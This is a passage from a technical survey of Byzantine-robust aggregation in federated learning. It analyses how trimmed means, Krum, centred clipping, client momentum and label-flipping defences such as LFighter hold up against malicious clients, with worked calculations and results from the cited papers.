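Even one malicious client in 100 can exploit this. If the trimmed mean removes one value from each end, that client can bias it by 0.027σ, about a quarter of the chance error in an average of 99 honest values. This bias would be undetectable in a single round, but it adds up faster than the chance error and overtakes it after 14 rounds. After 400 rounds, the accumulated bias is 11σ, while the accumulated chance error is 2σ.

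Organized noise and the partial-knowledge attack can each bias a trimmed mean by about 0.42σ per round when 20% of clients are malicious. With organized noise, the attackers draw new noise every round, so by the same arithmetic the biases add up to about 4σ after 100 rounds. In the partial-knowledge attack, they always push against the direction of honest training, so the total is 42σ if that direction stays the same.

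The error cannot keep growing in proportion to time, because honest gradients pull the parameter back toward its best value. For a loss of μx²/2, where x is the parameter's distance from its best value and μ is the curvature, the honest gradient is μx. A constant bias b in the gradient therefore moves x only until μx = b, which leaves the parameter b/μ from its best value. Smaller training steps reduce the random movement around that point but do not shift the point. When the curvature is low, b/μ can be large even for a tiny bias. A neural network's loss also has many poor places where training can settle, which is why El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a proof of convergence is not enough.

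### Two problems that look the same to the server

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that a server with no memory of earlier rounds can end up with an error that no amount of training removes. The theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if the clients' names were shuffled in each round. This includes the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and Bulyan, since they use only the current round.

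The proof compares two training problems with a single parameter x:

1. All the clients are honest. Each usually reports the gradient μx, but with a small probability p it reports a gradient lower by σ/√p. These rare gradients are genuine, and they put the best value of x at σ√p/μ.
2. Honest clients always report μx, so the best value of x is zero. The malicious clients imitate the rare low gradients, in the same numbers as chance would produce.

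The server receives the same collection of gradients in both problems and must give the same answer, so its answer is wrong for at least one of them. Karimireddy and colleagues set p to a sixth of the malicious share δ. With this choice, the probability is at least one half that the low gradients never outnumber the malicious clients available to imitate them. The remaining error in the loss is of order δσ²/μ.

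With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, p is 1/30. About three clients per round report a gradient 5.5σ below the others, and the best x is either 0.18σ/μ or zero, depending on whether those low gradients are honest. A server can distinguish the two cases by recording which client sent each gradient over many rounds. If every client is honest, each sends a low gradient once or twice in 50 rounds. Under attack, the 20 malicious clients send about eight each if they take turns, and the other 80 send none.

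The low gradients here are extreme outliers, so this result doesn't depend on moderate values. A trimmed mean would discard them, which is a mistake when they are honest. The theorem is weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that any rule which ignores history "can be made to eventually diverge". It proves a lower bound on the error, which becomes arbitrarily large only as μ approaches zero. The remedy requires the same clients to stay malicious throughout. If the attacker could control different clients in each round, the bound would apply to every method, with or without memory.

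Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that discarding honest outliers can reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. They made an unbalanced version of MNIST in which each class had half as many images as the one before, and divided it among 16 machines that computed each gradient from one image. The median and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because they ignored the other eight. The trimmed mean did not have this problem, but by default these experiments trimmed a fraction set by the share of malicious machines. That share was zero here, so the trimmed mean would have been a plain average.

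### Client momentum

The memory that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is momentum, a running average that each client keeps of its own gradients. In round t, the client computes a gradient gₜ and sends

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

With β = 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. Random errors in honest gradients partly cancel, while a constant malicious shift stays the same size. If the errors are independent from round to round, the honest spread falls by a factor of √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), to 0.23σ for β = 0.9 and 0.07σ for β = 0.99. A shift of 0.5σ, which Krum would have preferred to any honest update before averaging, is then 2.2 times the honest spread for β = 0.9 and 7 times for β = 0.99. To stay below Krum's limit of 1.28 times the honest spread, the attackers would have to reduce their shift to 0.29σ and 0.09σ, respectively.

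Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with their own rule, centred clipping. The server measures how far each client's vector lies from the previous round's result, shortens any difference longer than a set radius τ to exactly τ, and adds the average difference to the previous result. The server keeps every client's update, but no client can move the result by more than τ/n. They prove that the average squared gradient tends to zero during training, at a rate of order √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T), so the permanent error disappears. The guarantee is loose, since it covers at most 10% malicious clients and contains a constant of 4,000 that they did not try to improve.

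In experiments that went beyond that limit, they trained a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and compared β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99 under four attacks, including label flipping and two small-shift attacks. Without momentum, one of the small-shift attacks considerably reduced the accuracy of all the filters, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved every rule, especially against the small shifts, and centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

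The number of malicious clients is unclear because the main text gives 5 for three of the attacks and 11 for the fourth, but the appendix gives 11 throughout. For one small-shift attack, the appendix reports a shift of about 1.06σ, which matches its formula for 11 malicious clients, whereas 5 would give 0.25σ. That attack therefore probably involved 11 malicious clients, or 44% of the total, which is a much harder test than 5, or 20%. Karimireddy and colleagues also ran each experiment as few as two times.

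*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) reports similar results from a larger independent test, which ran 736 combinations of settings five times each, with two attacks and six defences. Wherever an attack had cut the best accuracy by at least 20%, momentum at the clients raised it again, recovering at least 20% in more than 60% of these cases.

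Later work found ways round centred clipping. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, agree that momentum leaves attackers less room, but point out that malicious clients can also use the previous round's result, the reference point for clipping. An attack that used this reference point, and assumed knowledge of the honest clients' data, lowered accuracy by up to 33% in the cases most favourable to the attacker. In tests by Jin and colleagues, accuracy with centred clipping fell to 10% on ResNet18, no better than guessing among ten classes. Clipping limits the length of a whole update, but a large change to a few parameters can fit within that limit.

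Non-IID data impose a more basic limit. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all honest clients estimate the same gradient, so their differences are random and average out. A client that holds only 3s and 8s differs from the others in the same way every round, and momentum preserves that difference just as it preserves an attack. If half the honest variance comes from such lasting differences, β = 0.99 reduces the spread only to 0.71σ, instead of 0.07σ. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) still lists non-IID data and very high dimension among the limitations of Byzantine-robust learning in general.

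Momentum also needs clients that return often, because a phone that the server picks once in several hundred rounds has no recent gradients to average. *DP-BREM* (2025) uses momentum for cross-silo federated learning, where the clients are usually a small number of organisations, such as hospitals, that can take part in every round.

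## Theorems on label flipping as a limited disturbance

The calculations so far let malicious clients send any numbers. A client that flips labels has less freedom, because its update has to come from training on real images. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this restriction to compare filters with the plain mean, and concludes that the plain mean resists label flipping better than the filters when clients' data differ enough.

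The analysis assumes that every client uses momentum and that a share δ of the clients is malicious. It measures how far each client's gradient is from the average honest gradient. The honest spread ξ is the largest such distance for any honest client, and A is the largest for any malicious client, both taken over all possible values of the model's parameters. A is finite for label flipping but unbounded for an attacker who can send anything.

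### Why a wrong label can only do so much

Peng and colleagues proved this for softmax regression, one of the simplest image classifiers. The model computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the pixels, then turns the K scores into probabilities p₁ to p_K that add up to one. For an image a with label b, the gradient for the weights of class k is

(pₖ − 1[k = b]) · a

where 1[k = b] is one for the labelled class and zero for the others. The label appears nowhere else in the formula. Changing it from 7 to 2 adds a to the gradient for class 7, subtracts a from the gradient for class 2, and leaves the other eight classes alone. However wrong the label is, the bracket stays between −1 and 1, so the size of the image limits the size of the gradient.

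If no pixel value is negative, A is at most 2√K · M, where M is the largest length of any client's average image. The same formula gives an upper limit for ξ. When each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, ξ is also at least (1 − 1/R)(1 − 1/K) · M, where R is the number of honest clients. With nine honest clients and ten classes, ξ is at least 0.8M and A is at most 6.3M, provided that the malicious client's images are about as large as the others'. "Of the same order" therefore means only that A is at most a fixed multiple of ξ, and in this example the multiple is nearly 8.

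An original calculation for the first round puts A and ξ much closer together. Suppose all the weights start at zero, so every class has a probability of 0.1, and the average image of each class has length 1. Nine honest clients each hold a different digit, and a malicious client holds the tenth and labels it as one of the other nine. If the average images of all the digits were identical, the malicious client would send exactly what the honest client with that other digit sends, and both would lie 0.94 from the honest average. If the average images had no pixels in common, the honest clients would lie 0.89 from the average and the malicious one 1.00. Real digits fall between these extremes, so A is at most 12% larger than ξ in this round.

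When the data are IID, differences among honest gradients no longer hide label flipping. Honest gradients nearly coincide, so ξ is close to zero, but a client that labels every digit y as 9 − y would still lie up to 0.45 from the average in the same units.

Peng and colleagues had no such proof for neural networks, so they measured both distances during training. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, A stayed within limits. The honest spread grew as the data became more unequal across clients, and came close to A when each client held one class.

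### Bias in units of the honest spread

To compare rules, Peng and colleagues use a single number, ρ. An aggregation rule is ρ-robust if, whatever the malicious clients send, the distance between its result and the honest average is at most

ρ × (the largest distance of any honest update from the honest average)

The eight honest clients who sent the integers 1 to 8 had an average of 4.5, and the farthest value was 3.5 from it. Two extreme malicious values on one side biased the trimmed mean by 1, which is 0.29 of that distance. For a single parameter where trimming removes every malicious value, Peng and colleagues prove that this ratio is at most δ/(1 − 2δ), which is 0.33 here. The plain mean isn't ρ-robust for any ρ, because one client can move it any distance.

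No rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when the malicious share is at most a third, or below 1 when the share is higher. The proof compares two cases in which the server receives the same updates but different clients are malicious. Suppose eight clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two that send 1 are malicious, the honest clients agree exactly, so a ρ-robust rule must return 0. If those two are honest and two of the clients that send 0 are malicious, the honest average is 0.25 and the farthest honest value is 0.75 away from it. The rule still returns 0 because its inputs are the same, so it ignores two honest clients with unusual data and errs by 0.25, a third of 0.75.

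For the trimmed mean, ρ is of order δ/(1 − 2δ), which matches this limit apart from constants and the effect of many dimensions. For centred clipping, it is of order √δ. For FABA, a filter that repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average of those remaining, ρ is of order δ/(1 − 3δ), so FABA has no guarantee once a third of the clients are malicious.

### The error that training cannot remove

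As before, training under a constant bias stops where the true gradient is as large as the bias. The bias of the plain mean is easy to find, since

plain mean − honest average = δ × (malicious average − honest average)

and its length is therefore at most δA. The bias of a ρ-robust filter is at most ρξ. Peng and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of order δ²A² for the plain mean and ρ²ξ² for a filter, plus terms that shrink towards zero as T grows. The same constant multiplies both expressions.

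The filter's error limit does not depend on A, so the filter has the same guarantee against label flipping as against random noise of any size. The remaining error depends on how much the honest clients' updates differ. The one-parameter calculation for the trimmed mean suggested the same.

The plain mean has the better guarantee when A/ξ is smaller than ρ/δ. If ρ = δ/(1 − 2δ), this threshold is 1.25 when 10% of clients are malicious, 2.5 at 30% and 5 at 40%. The table gives the remaining error when A and ξ both equal 1, with constants left out.

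| Malicious share | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | FABA | Centred clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 4 | no guarantee | 0.4 |

At 40%, the trimmed mean drops the highest 40% and the lowest 40% of the values for each parameter and averages the remaining fifth, so a few honest clients in the middle determine the result.

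These figures are upper limits, so a rule may do much better. The proof for the trimmed mean has an extra factor of 3 · min(√D, √R), where D is the number of parameters, because a bias on every parameter adds up over the whole update. With ten clients, one of them malicious, the full expressions, including constants, give ρ² = 0.08 for FABA, 1.3 for the trimmed mean and 2.4 for centred clipping, against δ² = 0.01 for the plain mean. A server that copied one honest client's update would have a ρ² of at most 1. The guarantees for the trimmed mean and centred clipping are therefore too loose to show that the plain mean is better than either.

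### Why no rule can do much better

The lower bound is firmer. Peng and colleagues prove that any method which does not know who is honest can end up with an average squared gradient of at least δ²/8 times the smaller of A² and ξ². As in the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues, the proof uses two training problems that look the same to the server:

1. Every client has one of two loss functions, depending on its label. Of ten clients, nine have label 1 and one has label 2.
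2. In the first problem, the client with label 2 is malicious. The server should minimise the loss for label 1 alone.
3. In the second problem, the client with label 2 is honest, and one of the nine others is malicious. The honest average should then give label 2 a weight of one ninth.
4. The server receives the same gradients in both problems, so it ends up with the same model. The true gradients of the two problems differ by δc at every point, where c is the smaller of A and ξ. At least one of them must therefore have a length of δc/2 or more at the model the server has chosen.

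Unlike in that theorem, recording which client sent each gradient does not help here, because the unusual client sends the same gradient in every round whether it is honest or not. A hospital with rare patients may differ from the rest just as consistently as a hospital with wrong labels. The server can tell the two apart only by using outside information, such as a set of examples it knows to be correct.

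When A is at most about as large as ξ, the plain mean's error of δ²A² matches the lower bound up to a constant, so no filter can improve on it by more than a constant factor. On IID data, ξ is much smaller than A and the lower bound falls with ξ². The plain mean's error is then far above the bound, so a filter could do much better. The theory therefore supports using the plain mean only when the data are very unequal.

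### Experiments with one malicious client in ten

Peng and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of them malicious. They trained softmax regression and a small network with two layers of 50 units on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The data were IID, mildly unequal or split so that each client held one class. The malicious client either changed each label y to 9 − y or gave each image the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. They compared the plain mean, the trimmed mean, FABA, centred clipping and LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping that clusters the gradients and discards the smaller and denser cluster.

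In softmax regression on IID data, all the filters came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, and the plain mean was visibly worse. On mildly unequal data, FABA and LFighter did best. With one class per client, every rule lost accuracy, and the plain mean lost the least. In the two neural networks, the plain mean did about as well as the filters on IID data. With one class per client, every rule again lost accuracy and the plain mean lost the least, while the trimmed mean failed altogether. With two or three malicious clients out of ten, every rule did worse on the one-class split, but the plain mean was still generally the best.

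However, the one-class split favours the plain mean. Only the malicious client has data from its class, so the model could not learn to recognise that class even with a perfect filter. Removing the client would only protect the other nine classes from interference.

A second experiment avoids some of this problem by gradually varying how much the clients' data differ. Peng and colleagues trained the small MNIST network on random splits controlled by a number β, where a smaller β gives each client a more uneven mix of digits. They also varied the share of the malicious client's labels they flipped, from none to all. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of their six values of β.

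| Split | Flipped labels | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter | Centred clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 5, nearly equal | none | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| β = 5, nearly equal | all | 94.2 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| β = 0.1, unequal | none | 94.1 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| β = 0.1, unequal | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 83.1 |
| β = 0.01, very unequal | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 91.6 |
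| β = 0.01, very unequal | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 82.8 |

On the most unequal split, the trimmed mean scores 14.5 percentage points lower than the plain mean when no client flips labels. Flipping all the malicious client's labels lowers the trimmed mean's score by another 7.5 points, slightly less than the 9.5 points the plain mean loses. About two thirds of the trimmed mean's total loss therefore comes from filtering honest clients. A reader who compared the two methods only under attack would have attributed the whole difference to label flipping.

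The rows for β = 0.1 show that very unequal data do not always favour the plain mean. With all labels flipped, FABA and LFighter beat it by 11 points. Both also did slightly better than with no flipping, presumably because the wrong labels make the malicious client easier to identify. The plain mean still reached 92.8% with 80% of the labels flipped, but it fell by nearly ten points when all were flipped, which is about what the model would lose if it stopped recognising one of the ten digits. At β = 0.03 with all labels flipped, LFighter still beat the plain mean by 94.0% to 83.1%.

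The limits also poorly predict how the filters rank. Centred clipping has the worst guarantee at δ = 0.1 but performs best in the bottom row, where the trimmed mean performs worst. The results have no error ranges, and because the data are split randomly and only one client is malicious, they may depend heavily on which digits that client holds.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks without a server, in which each client averages its own model with those of its neighbours. A filter must then handle the malicious share in one client's neighbourhood, which can be much higher than the share in the whole network. If one client in ten is malicious, a client with two neighbours may still combine one malicious model with two honest ones. The factor (δ/(1 − 2δ))² is 1 for a share of one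 third, compared with 0.016 for one tenth. The weighted mean's error depends on the share in the whole network, not on how the clients are connected. On MNIST with one digit per client, the weighted mean performed well on both networks tested, while five filters did worse than it on one of them.

### How much harm bad data can do

Label flipping can still do harm when A is finite, and results on other kinds of data poisoning seem at first to contradict the idea that it is a weak attack. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that a client with bad data can do as much damage as one that writes its own gradients, if the gradients settle to a fixed value and the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where training can get stuck.

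The setting is personalised federated learning, in which every user keeps a local model and a penalty ties it to a shared global one. The proof first shows that a client that always reports the same well-chosen local model can achieve whatever a gradient attack that converges achieves. It then shows that a client can get close to that local model by training honestly on enough data labelled to fit it. For linear classifiers, enough randomly chosen points with wrong labels would do, though the number might be impractically large.

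Farhadkhani and colleagues' result differs from Peng and colleagues' because it lets a client gain influence by adding data. In the 2024 theory, each client's loss is an average over its examples, so a client with twice as many wrong labels has no more influence on the model. Farhadkhani and colleagues add up the losses instead. With enough data, an attacker can hold its local model as far from the global one as it likes, and under a squared-distance penalty the pull on the global model grows with that distance, so A has no limit. Ordinary federated averaging lies between the two because it gives more weight to clients with more examples. There, δ should be the malicious share of all the examples that clients report, which may be higher than the malicious share of clients.

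An experiment by Farhadkhani and colleagues supports this explanation. One attacker faced ten honest users with 6,000 MNIST images each and tried to make the global model classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded when the penalty was the squared distance but failed when it was the plain distance, which caps every user's pull at the same strength. This attack used gradients, but a version with only 2,000 specially made images also worked against the squared-distance penalty.

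Because of the equivalence, impossibility results also apply to data poisoning. If F of N users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest average will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models. With 20 malicious users out of 100, this bound is a quarter of that largest distance. Here, too, the unavoidable error grows with the differences between honest users.

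The proof does not cover deep networks, except when only the last layer is still training. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) shows that data poisoning can imitate a gradient attack on neural networks too. In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a model to random guessing. However, the attacker in that paper creates whole data points, which gives far more control than changing the labels on existing images.

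*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who can change only labels. It reports serious losses of accuracy with 5% of the labels altered, much larger than those caused by the same number of random flips. The attack also worked against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, where its effect approached that of a well-known attack that shifts updates by a small amount. For a fixed number of flips, an attacker with access to more of the data did more harm than one who flipped a larger share of a smaller part. The attacker can see the model and the gradients in every round and choose new labels each time. Most experiments on label flipping use fixed swaps, which need none of this knowledge, so their results probably understate what an informed attacker could do with labels alone.

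These losses can occur even when A is finite. Peng and colleagues' theorem bounds the average squared gradient, not the loss of accuracy, which can still be large where the curvature is low. Their assumptions also hold for any choice of wrong labels, so the plain mean keeps the same guarantee against a well-informed label-flipping attacker, with A set to its worst-case value.

Once a good filter is in place, arbitrary updates can't raise training error more than bad data can, apart from constants. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best guarantee against arbitrary updates already matches the lowest error possible under data poisoning. The paper also points out that the 2022 equivalence concerns plain averaging, so that result can't establish the same for filters.

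Boudou and colleagues found that data poisoning and arbitrary updates affect generalisation differently, where generalisation is how well the model does on examples it has not seen. They measured how far a change to one honest training example can alter the finished model's loss. With f malicious clients out of n, data poisoning adds an amount of order f/(n − f) to this effect, while arbitrary updates add at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third of the clients are malicious. For 5 malicious clients out of 15, these expressions are 0.5 and 1, and for 7 out of 15 they are 0.88 and 2.6. An attacker who writes updates directly can watch the other clients and adjust its updates when one honest example changes, whereas a client with poisoned data has to follow the gradients of the data it started with.

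The proof covers convex losses and one particular filter, which keeps the group of n − f gradients that vary least in any direction. It does not establish a gap when fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, although arbitrary updates also did more harm in a small simulation of that case with 15 clients. It also assumes that poisoned clients fix their data before training starts, so it does not cover attackers who choose new labels in each round, as El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker does.

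## Measurements of what label-flipped updates look like

Peng and colleagues' bounds limit how far a label flipper's update can lie from the honest ones, but don't show which parts of the update differ. An update contains thousands or millions of numbers, and a difference that is obvious in a few hundred of them can be too small to notice in the total. A short calculation gives the exact difference for the last layer of a network, but the difference in the other layers has to be measured.

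### What a flipped label changes

A neural network that classifies images usually ends in a softmax regression, which works on the outputs of the last hidden layer instead of on pixels. Call this list of outputs h. In the digit-reading network of McMahan and colleagues, h has 200 numbers, and each of the ten classes has a row of 200 weights and one constant, the bias. For an image with label b, the gradient for the weights in row k has the same form as in Peng and colleagues' softmax regression, with h in place of the image:

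(pₖ − 1[k = b]) · h

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and 1[k = b] is 1 for the labelled class b and 0 for the others. The bias gradient is just the bracketed term.

Relabelling an image from a source class s to a target class t therefore adds h to the gradient for row s and subtracts h from the gradient for row t. Training moves parameters against the gradient, so the network becomes less likely to predict s for such images and more likely to predict t. Rows s and t together hold 402 of the network's 199,210 parameters, or about 0.2%.

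A flipped label also changes the gradients in earlier layers. Backpropagation computes gradients from the last layer back to the first, and the flip adds wₛ − wₜ to the error signal that reaches the last hidden layer, where wₛ and wₜ are the weights in the two rows. The change then spreads to every earlier layer. But according to *FedSECA* (2024), flipping mainly disturbs the gradients near the output, and most of the others stay close to those of honest clients.

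The change in each row is h at every stage of training, but the honest gradient varies as training proceeds. The table gives an original calculation for one source-class image. It covers only the output weights and gives lengths as multiples of the length of h.

| Network's current prediction | Honest gradient | Flipped gradient | Angle between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 for every class | 0.95 | 0.95 | 96° |
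| 0.99 for the source class | 0.01 | 1.41 | 138° |
| 0.5 for the source, 0.5 for the target | 0.71 | 0.71 | 180° |
| 0.99 for the target class | 1.41 | 0.01 | 138° |

A label flipper's gradient stands out by size most clearly when the attack is failing. At the start of training, the flipped and honest gradients are equally long. Once the network assigns 99% probability to the image's correct label, the flipped gradient is more than 130 times as long as the honest one. If the attack succeeds and the network assigns high probability to the wrong label, the honest clients send the long gradients and the flippers send gradients close to zero.

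A client's gradient is an average over all its images, so if one image in ten comes from the source class, flipping that class's labels changes the average by only about 0.14 times the length of a typical h. The client also takes many training steps per round, and the gradient on the two rows shrinks as its local copy of the network learns the wrong labels.

The result looks larger or smaller depending on what the server measures. Suppose honest clients vary independently on each parameter with standard deviation σ, and a flipper's update varies in the same way but is shifted by 3.5σ on each of the 402 parameters. Its distance from an honest update is only 0.6% greater than the distance between two honest updates. The difference is 49% on the output layer alone and 167% on the two rows alone. Because Krum compares whole updates, the shift would barely change its scores. A trimmed mean would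 remove most of the shifted values but, with 20% of clients malicious, would still have its usual bias of about 0.42σ on each of the 402 parameters.

### One client trained twice

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) compared an honest and a label-flipped update from the same client. They divided CIFAR-10 at random among 20 clients and used ResNet18, which has about 11 million parameters. One client trained on its true labels, then trained again after relabelling its cat images as dogs. In the table, a neuron means one row of the output layer.

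| Part of the update | Honest length | Flipped length | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Cat and dog neurons | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other eight neurons | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The label-flipped update and the honest update have nearly the same length and direction overall. On the cat and dog neurons, the flipped update is 2.8 times as long as the honest one, and the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Jebreel and colleagues explain that the full updates look similar because early layers extract features that all classes share, many parameters are redundant, and backpropagation mixes the effect of these two neurons with that of all the others.

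The figures for the whole update are weaker evidence than they look. Two vectors of that length at an angle of 0.41° are about 2,500 apart, whereas the output-layer parts are only about 100 apart. Most of the difference, though tiny relative to the update's length, therefore lies outside the output layer. Some of it may come from the random order of training images, but Jebreel and colleagues do not report how far apart two honest runs would be, so there is no baseline for comparison.

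The length is also puzzling. Jebreel and colleagues define a gradient as the change in the parameters divided by the learning rate, which was 0.01. If the table follows this definition, a typical parameter changed by about 1 in a single round, which is implausible for a trained weight. The vector may include quantities that depend little on labels, such as the running statistics in ResNet18's normalisation layers, and these would make any two updates look alike. The output-layer figures do not have this problem, although the lengths for the layer's two groups of neurons should combine to 60 and 92, not 73 and 100.

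El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi measured gradient lengths for their more informed attack, which chooses new labels in every round to turn the average gradient away from its honest direction. The data were IID and every image was scaled to length one. On average, an attacker's gradient was between 1.0004 and 1.028 times as long as an honest one, depending on the data and the model, so a filter that checks only length would miss the attack. They did not report angles, although the attack works by changing direction. The lengths may have been similar partly because the low learning rate, 0.001, kept the network's predictions uncertain, as in the first row of the calculation above.

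Attackers can also make label-flipped updates large on purpose. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) describes an attack on the plain average that trains on very large amounts of label-flipped data to produce updates with a large norm (length). The server cannot see how many examples a client has, so it cannot easily rule this out. The size of a label-flipped update therefore depends on how much data the attacker flips and how long the client trains, so it is not always moderate.

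### Separating many clients

Comparing two updates doesn't show how much honest clients' updates differ from one another. Jebreel and colleagues therefore plotted all clients' updates using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They kept the first two directions, so each update became a point on a two-dimensional chart.

On IID data, the flippers formed a separate cluster in a small MNIST network of about 22,000 parameters, whether the chart used whole updates, the output layer or just the two neurons. In ResNet18, the output layer and the two neurons separated the groups, but whole updates did not. When the clients held mildly unequal mixes of classes, the groups were harder to separate even in the small network, and in ResNet18 only the two neurons still separated them clearly. In all these tests, 30% of the clients were flippers.

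The two neurons also remained distinctive as training went on. With 10% or 30% flippers, their gradients stayed larger in magnitude than the other neurons' gradients, which shrank as the network improved. Honest clients and flippers agree about the other classes, so the errors on those classes diminish, but on the source class each group's updates keep counteracting the other's.

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, 2020) had already found clusters of this kind using only the source class's row. They divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at random among 50 clients, and the server picked five clients in each of 200 rounds. For each update after round 10, they took the change in the parameters connected to the source class's output, then put these changes on a common scale and reduced them to two components. The flippers formed a visibly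 separate cluster in both datasets, whether they made up 2%, 4%, 10% or 20% of the clients.

This evidence consists of charts without detection rates, and all the data were IID. Each chart pools updates from about 190 rounds, so with one flipper among 50 clients, it includes about 19 flipped updates among 950. A filter such as the trimmed mean uses only the five updates from a single round, of which at most one is flipped, so it cannot find a cluster that takes many rounds to appear. A server that keeps past updates must also identify which class to examine or repeat the analysis for every class.

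### A filter that looks at two neurons

Jebreel and colleagues turned their measurements into a defence, which the journal version, *LFighter* (2024), names in its title. When data are IID or mildly unequal, it works as follows in each round:

1. The server takes the output-layer gradient from every client's update.
2. For each neuron, it adds up the lengths of the clients' gradients. It treats the two neurons with the largest totals as the likely source and target.
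3. It divides the clients into two clusters according to their gradients on these two neurons.
4. It scores each cluster by its share of the clients and by how widely its directions vary, and discards the cluster with the lower score.
5. It averages the remaining updates.

Small or tight clusters get a low score, because attackers who flip labels share one aim and their updates resemble each other more than honest ones do. *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) reports the same uniformity for backdoor attacks, which train the network to give a wrong answer when an image contains a particular pattern.

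On IID MNIST, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum withstood up to 40% label-flipping clients as well as LFighter did. On IID CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, all three lost accuracy as the number of such clients rose, while LFighter held up even at 50%. The updates contained the information LFighter relied on, but the other filters could not use it.

Jebreel and colleagues attribute these failures to the size of the network, since the other filters consider whole updates. This is a good explanation for Multi-Krum but not for the median or the trimmed mean, which treat each parameter separately, so adding ten million other parameters does not change how they aggregate the two rows. The bias that remains after trimming is a more likely cause, because it grows with the spread of honest updates on those rows, and CIFAR-10 images vary more than handwritten digits.

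Whether similar updates indicate an attack also depends on the data. FoolsGold, another defence, reduces the weight of clients whose output-layer updates resemble each other. It worked on IID CIFAR-10, where the label flippers' updates were more alike than the honest clients'. On IID MNIST, where the honest clients' updates were also very similar, it penalised honest clients and let some flippers through, and the model classified almost every 7 as a 1.

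LFighter always splits the clients into two clusters and discards one, even when nobody is attacking. This does little harm on IID data, because the remaining clients hold the same kinds of images. In Peng and colleagues' experiments without flipped labels, LFighter scored 7.8 points below the plain mean on the most unequal split, probably in part because it discarded a cluster.

### Honest clients that lack a class

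A client that relabels all its 7s as 1s has no images labelled 7, and neither does an honest client whose owner never writes a 7. In both cases, every image adds p₇ · h to the gradient for row 7 and none subtracts from it, so both updates lower the score for 7. On row 1, the label-flipping client's update looks like that of an honest client with more 1s than usual.

The flipper still differs from the honest client in having pictures of 7s. Early in training this hardly matters, because p₇ is about 0.1 for every image and a 7 affects the row about as much as a 3 does. Once the network recognises 7s, p₇ is close to one on the flipper's 7s and close to zero on nearly all of the honest client's images, so the flipper's gradient for row 7 becomes much longer. If unequal data or the attack keeps the network from recognising 7s well, the difference in gradient length may never become large.

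A server can infer a client's mix of classes from the same rows. *Fed-Listing* (2026) uses last-layer gradients to infer clients' labels in networks trained on graphs, including when some classes are missing. Jebreel and colleagues suggest using the signs of the bias gradients for a similar purpose, since a class's bias gradient is negative when a client has only that class and positive when it has none of it.

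In an MNIST experiment by Jebreel and colleagues, every client held a single class, and four of the ten clients with 7s relabelled them as 1s. The updates from each class formed their own cluster, and the flippers' updates lay very close to those of the honest clients with 1s. For this case, the researchers use a different version of LFighter that allows more than two clusters. When two clusters have their longest gradient on the same neuron, this version discards the smaller one. This works only if there are fewer flippers than honest clients with the target class, and the server must first find out how the data are distributed.

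The same split, in which only ten of the 100 clients held 7s, shows how much honest data a filter can lose. Jebreel and colleagues measured how unstable the accuracy on 7s was during training by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. With no attackers, this ratio was 0.27 under plain-mean aggregation and 2.50 under median aggregation. With 30% label flippers, Multi-Krum recognised no 7s in any round. The 30% presumably refers to the ten clients that held 7s, which would mean three attackers among the 100.

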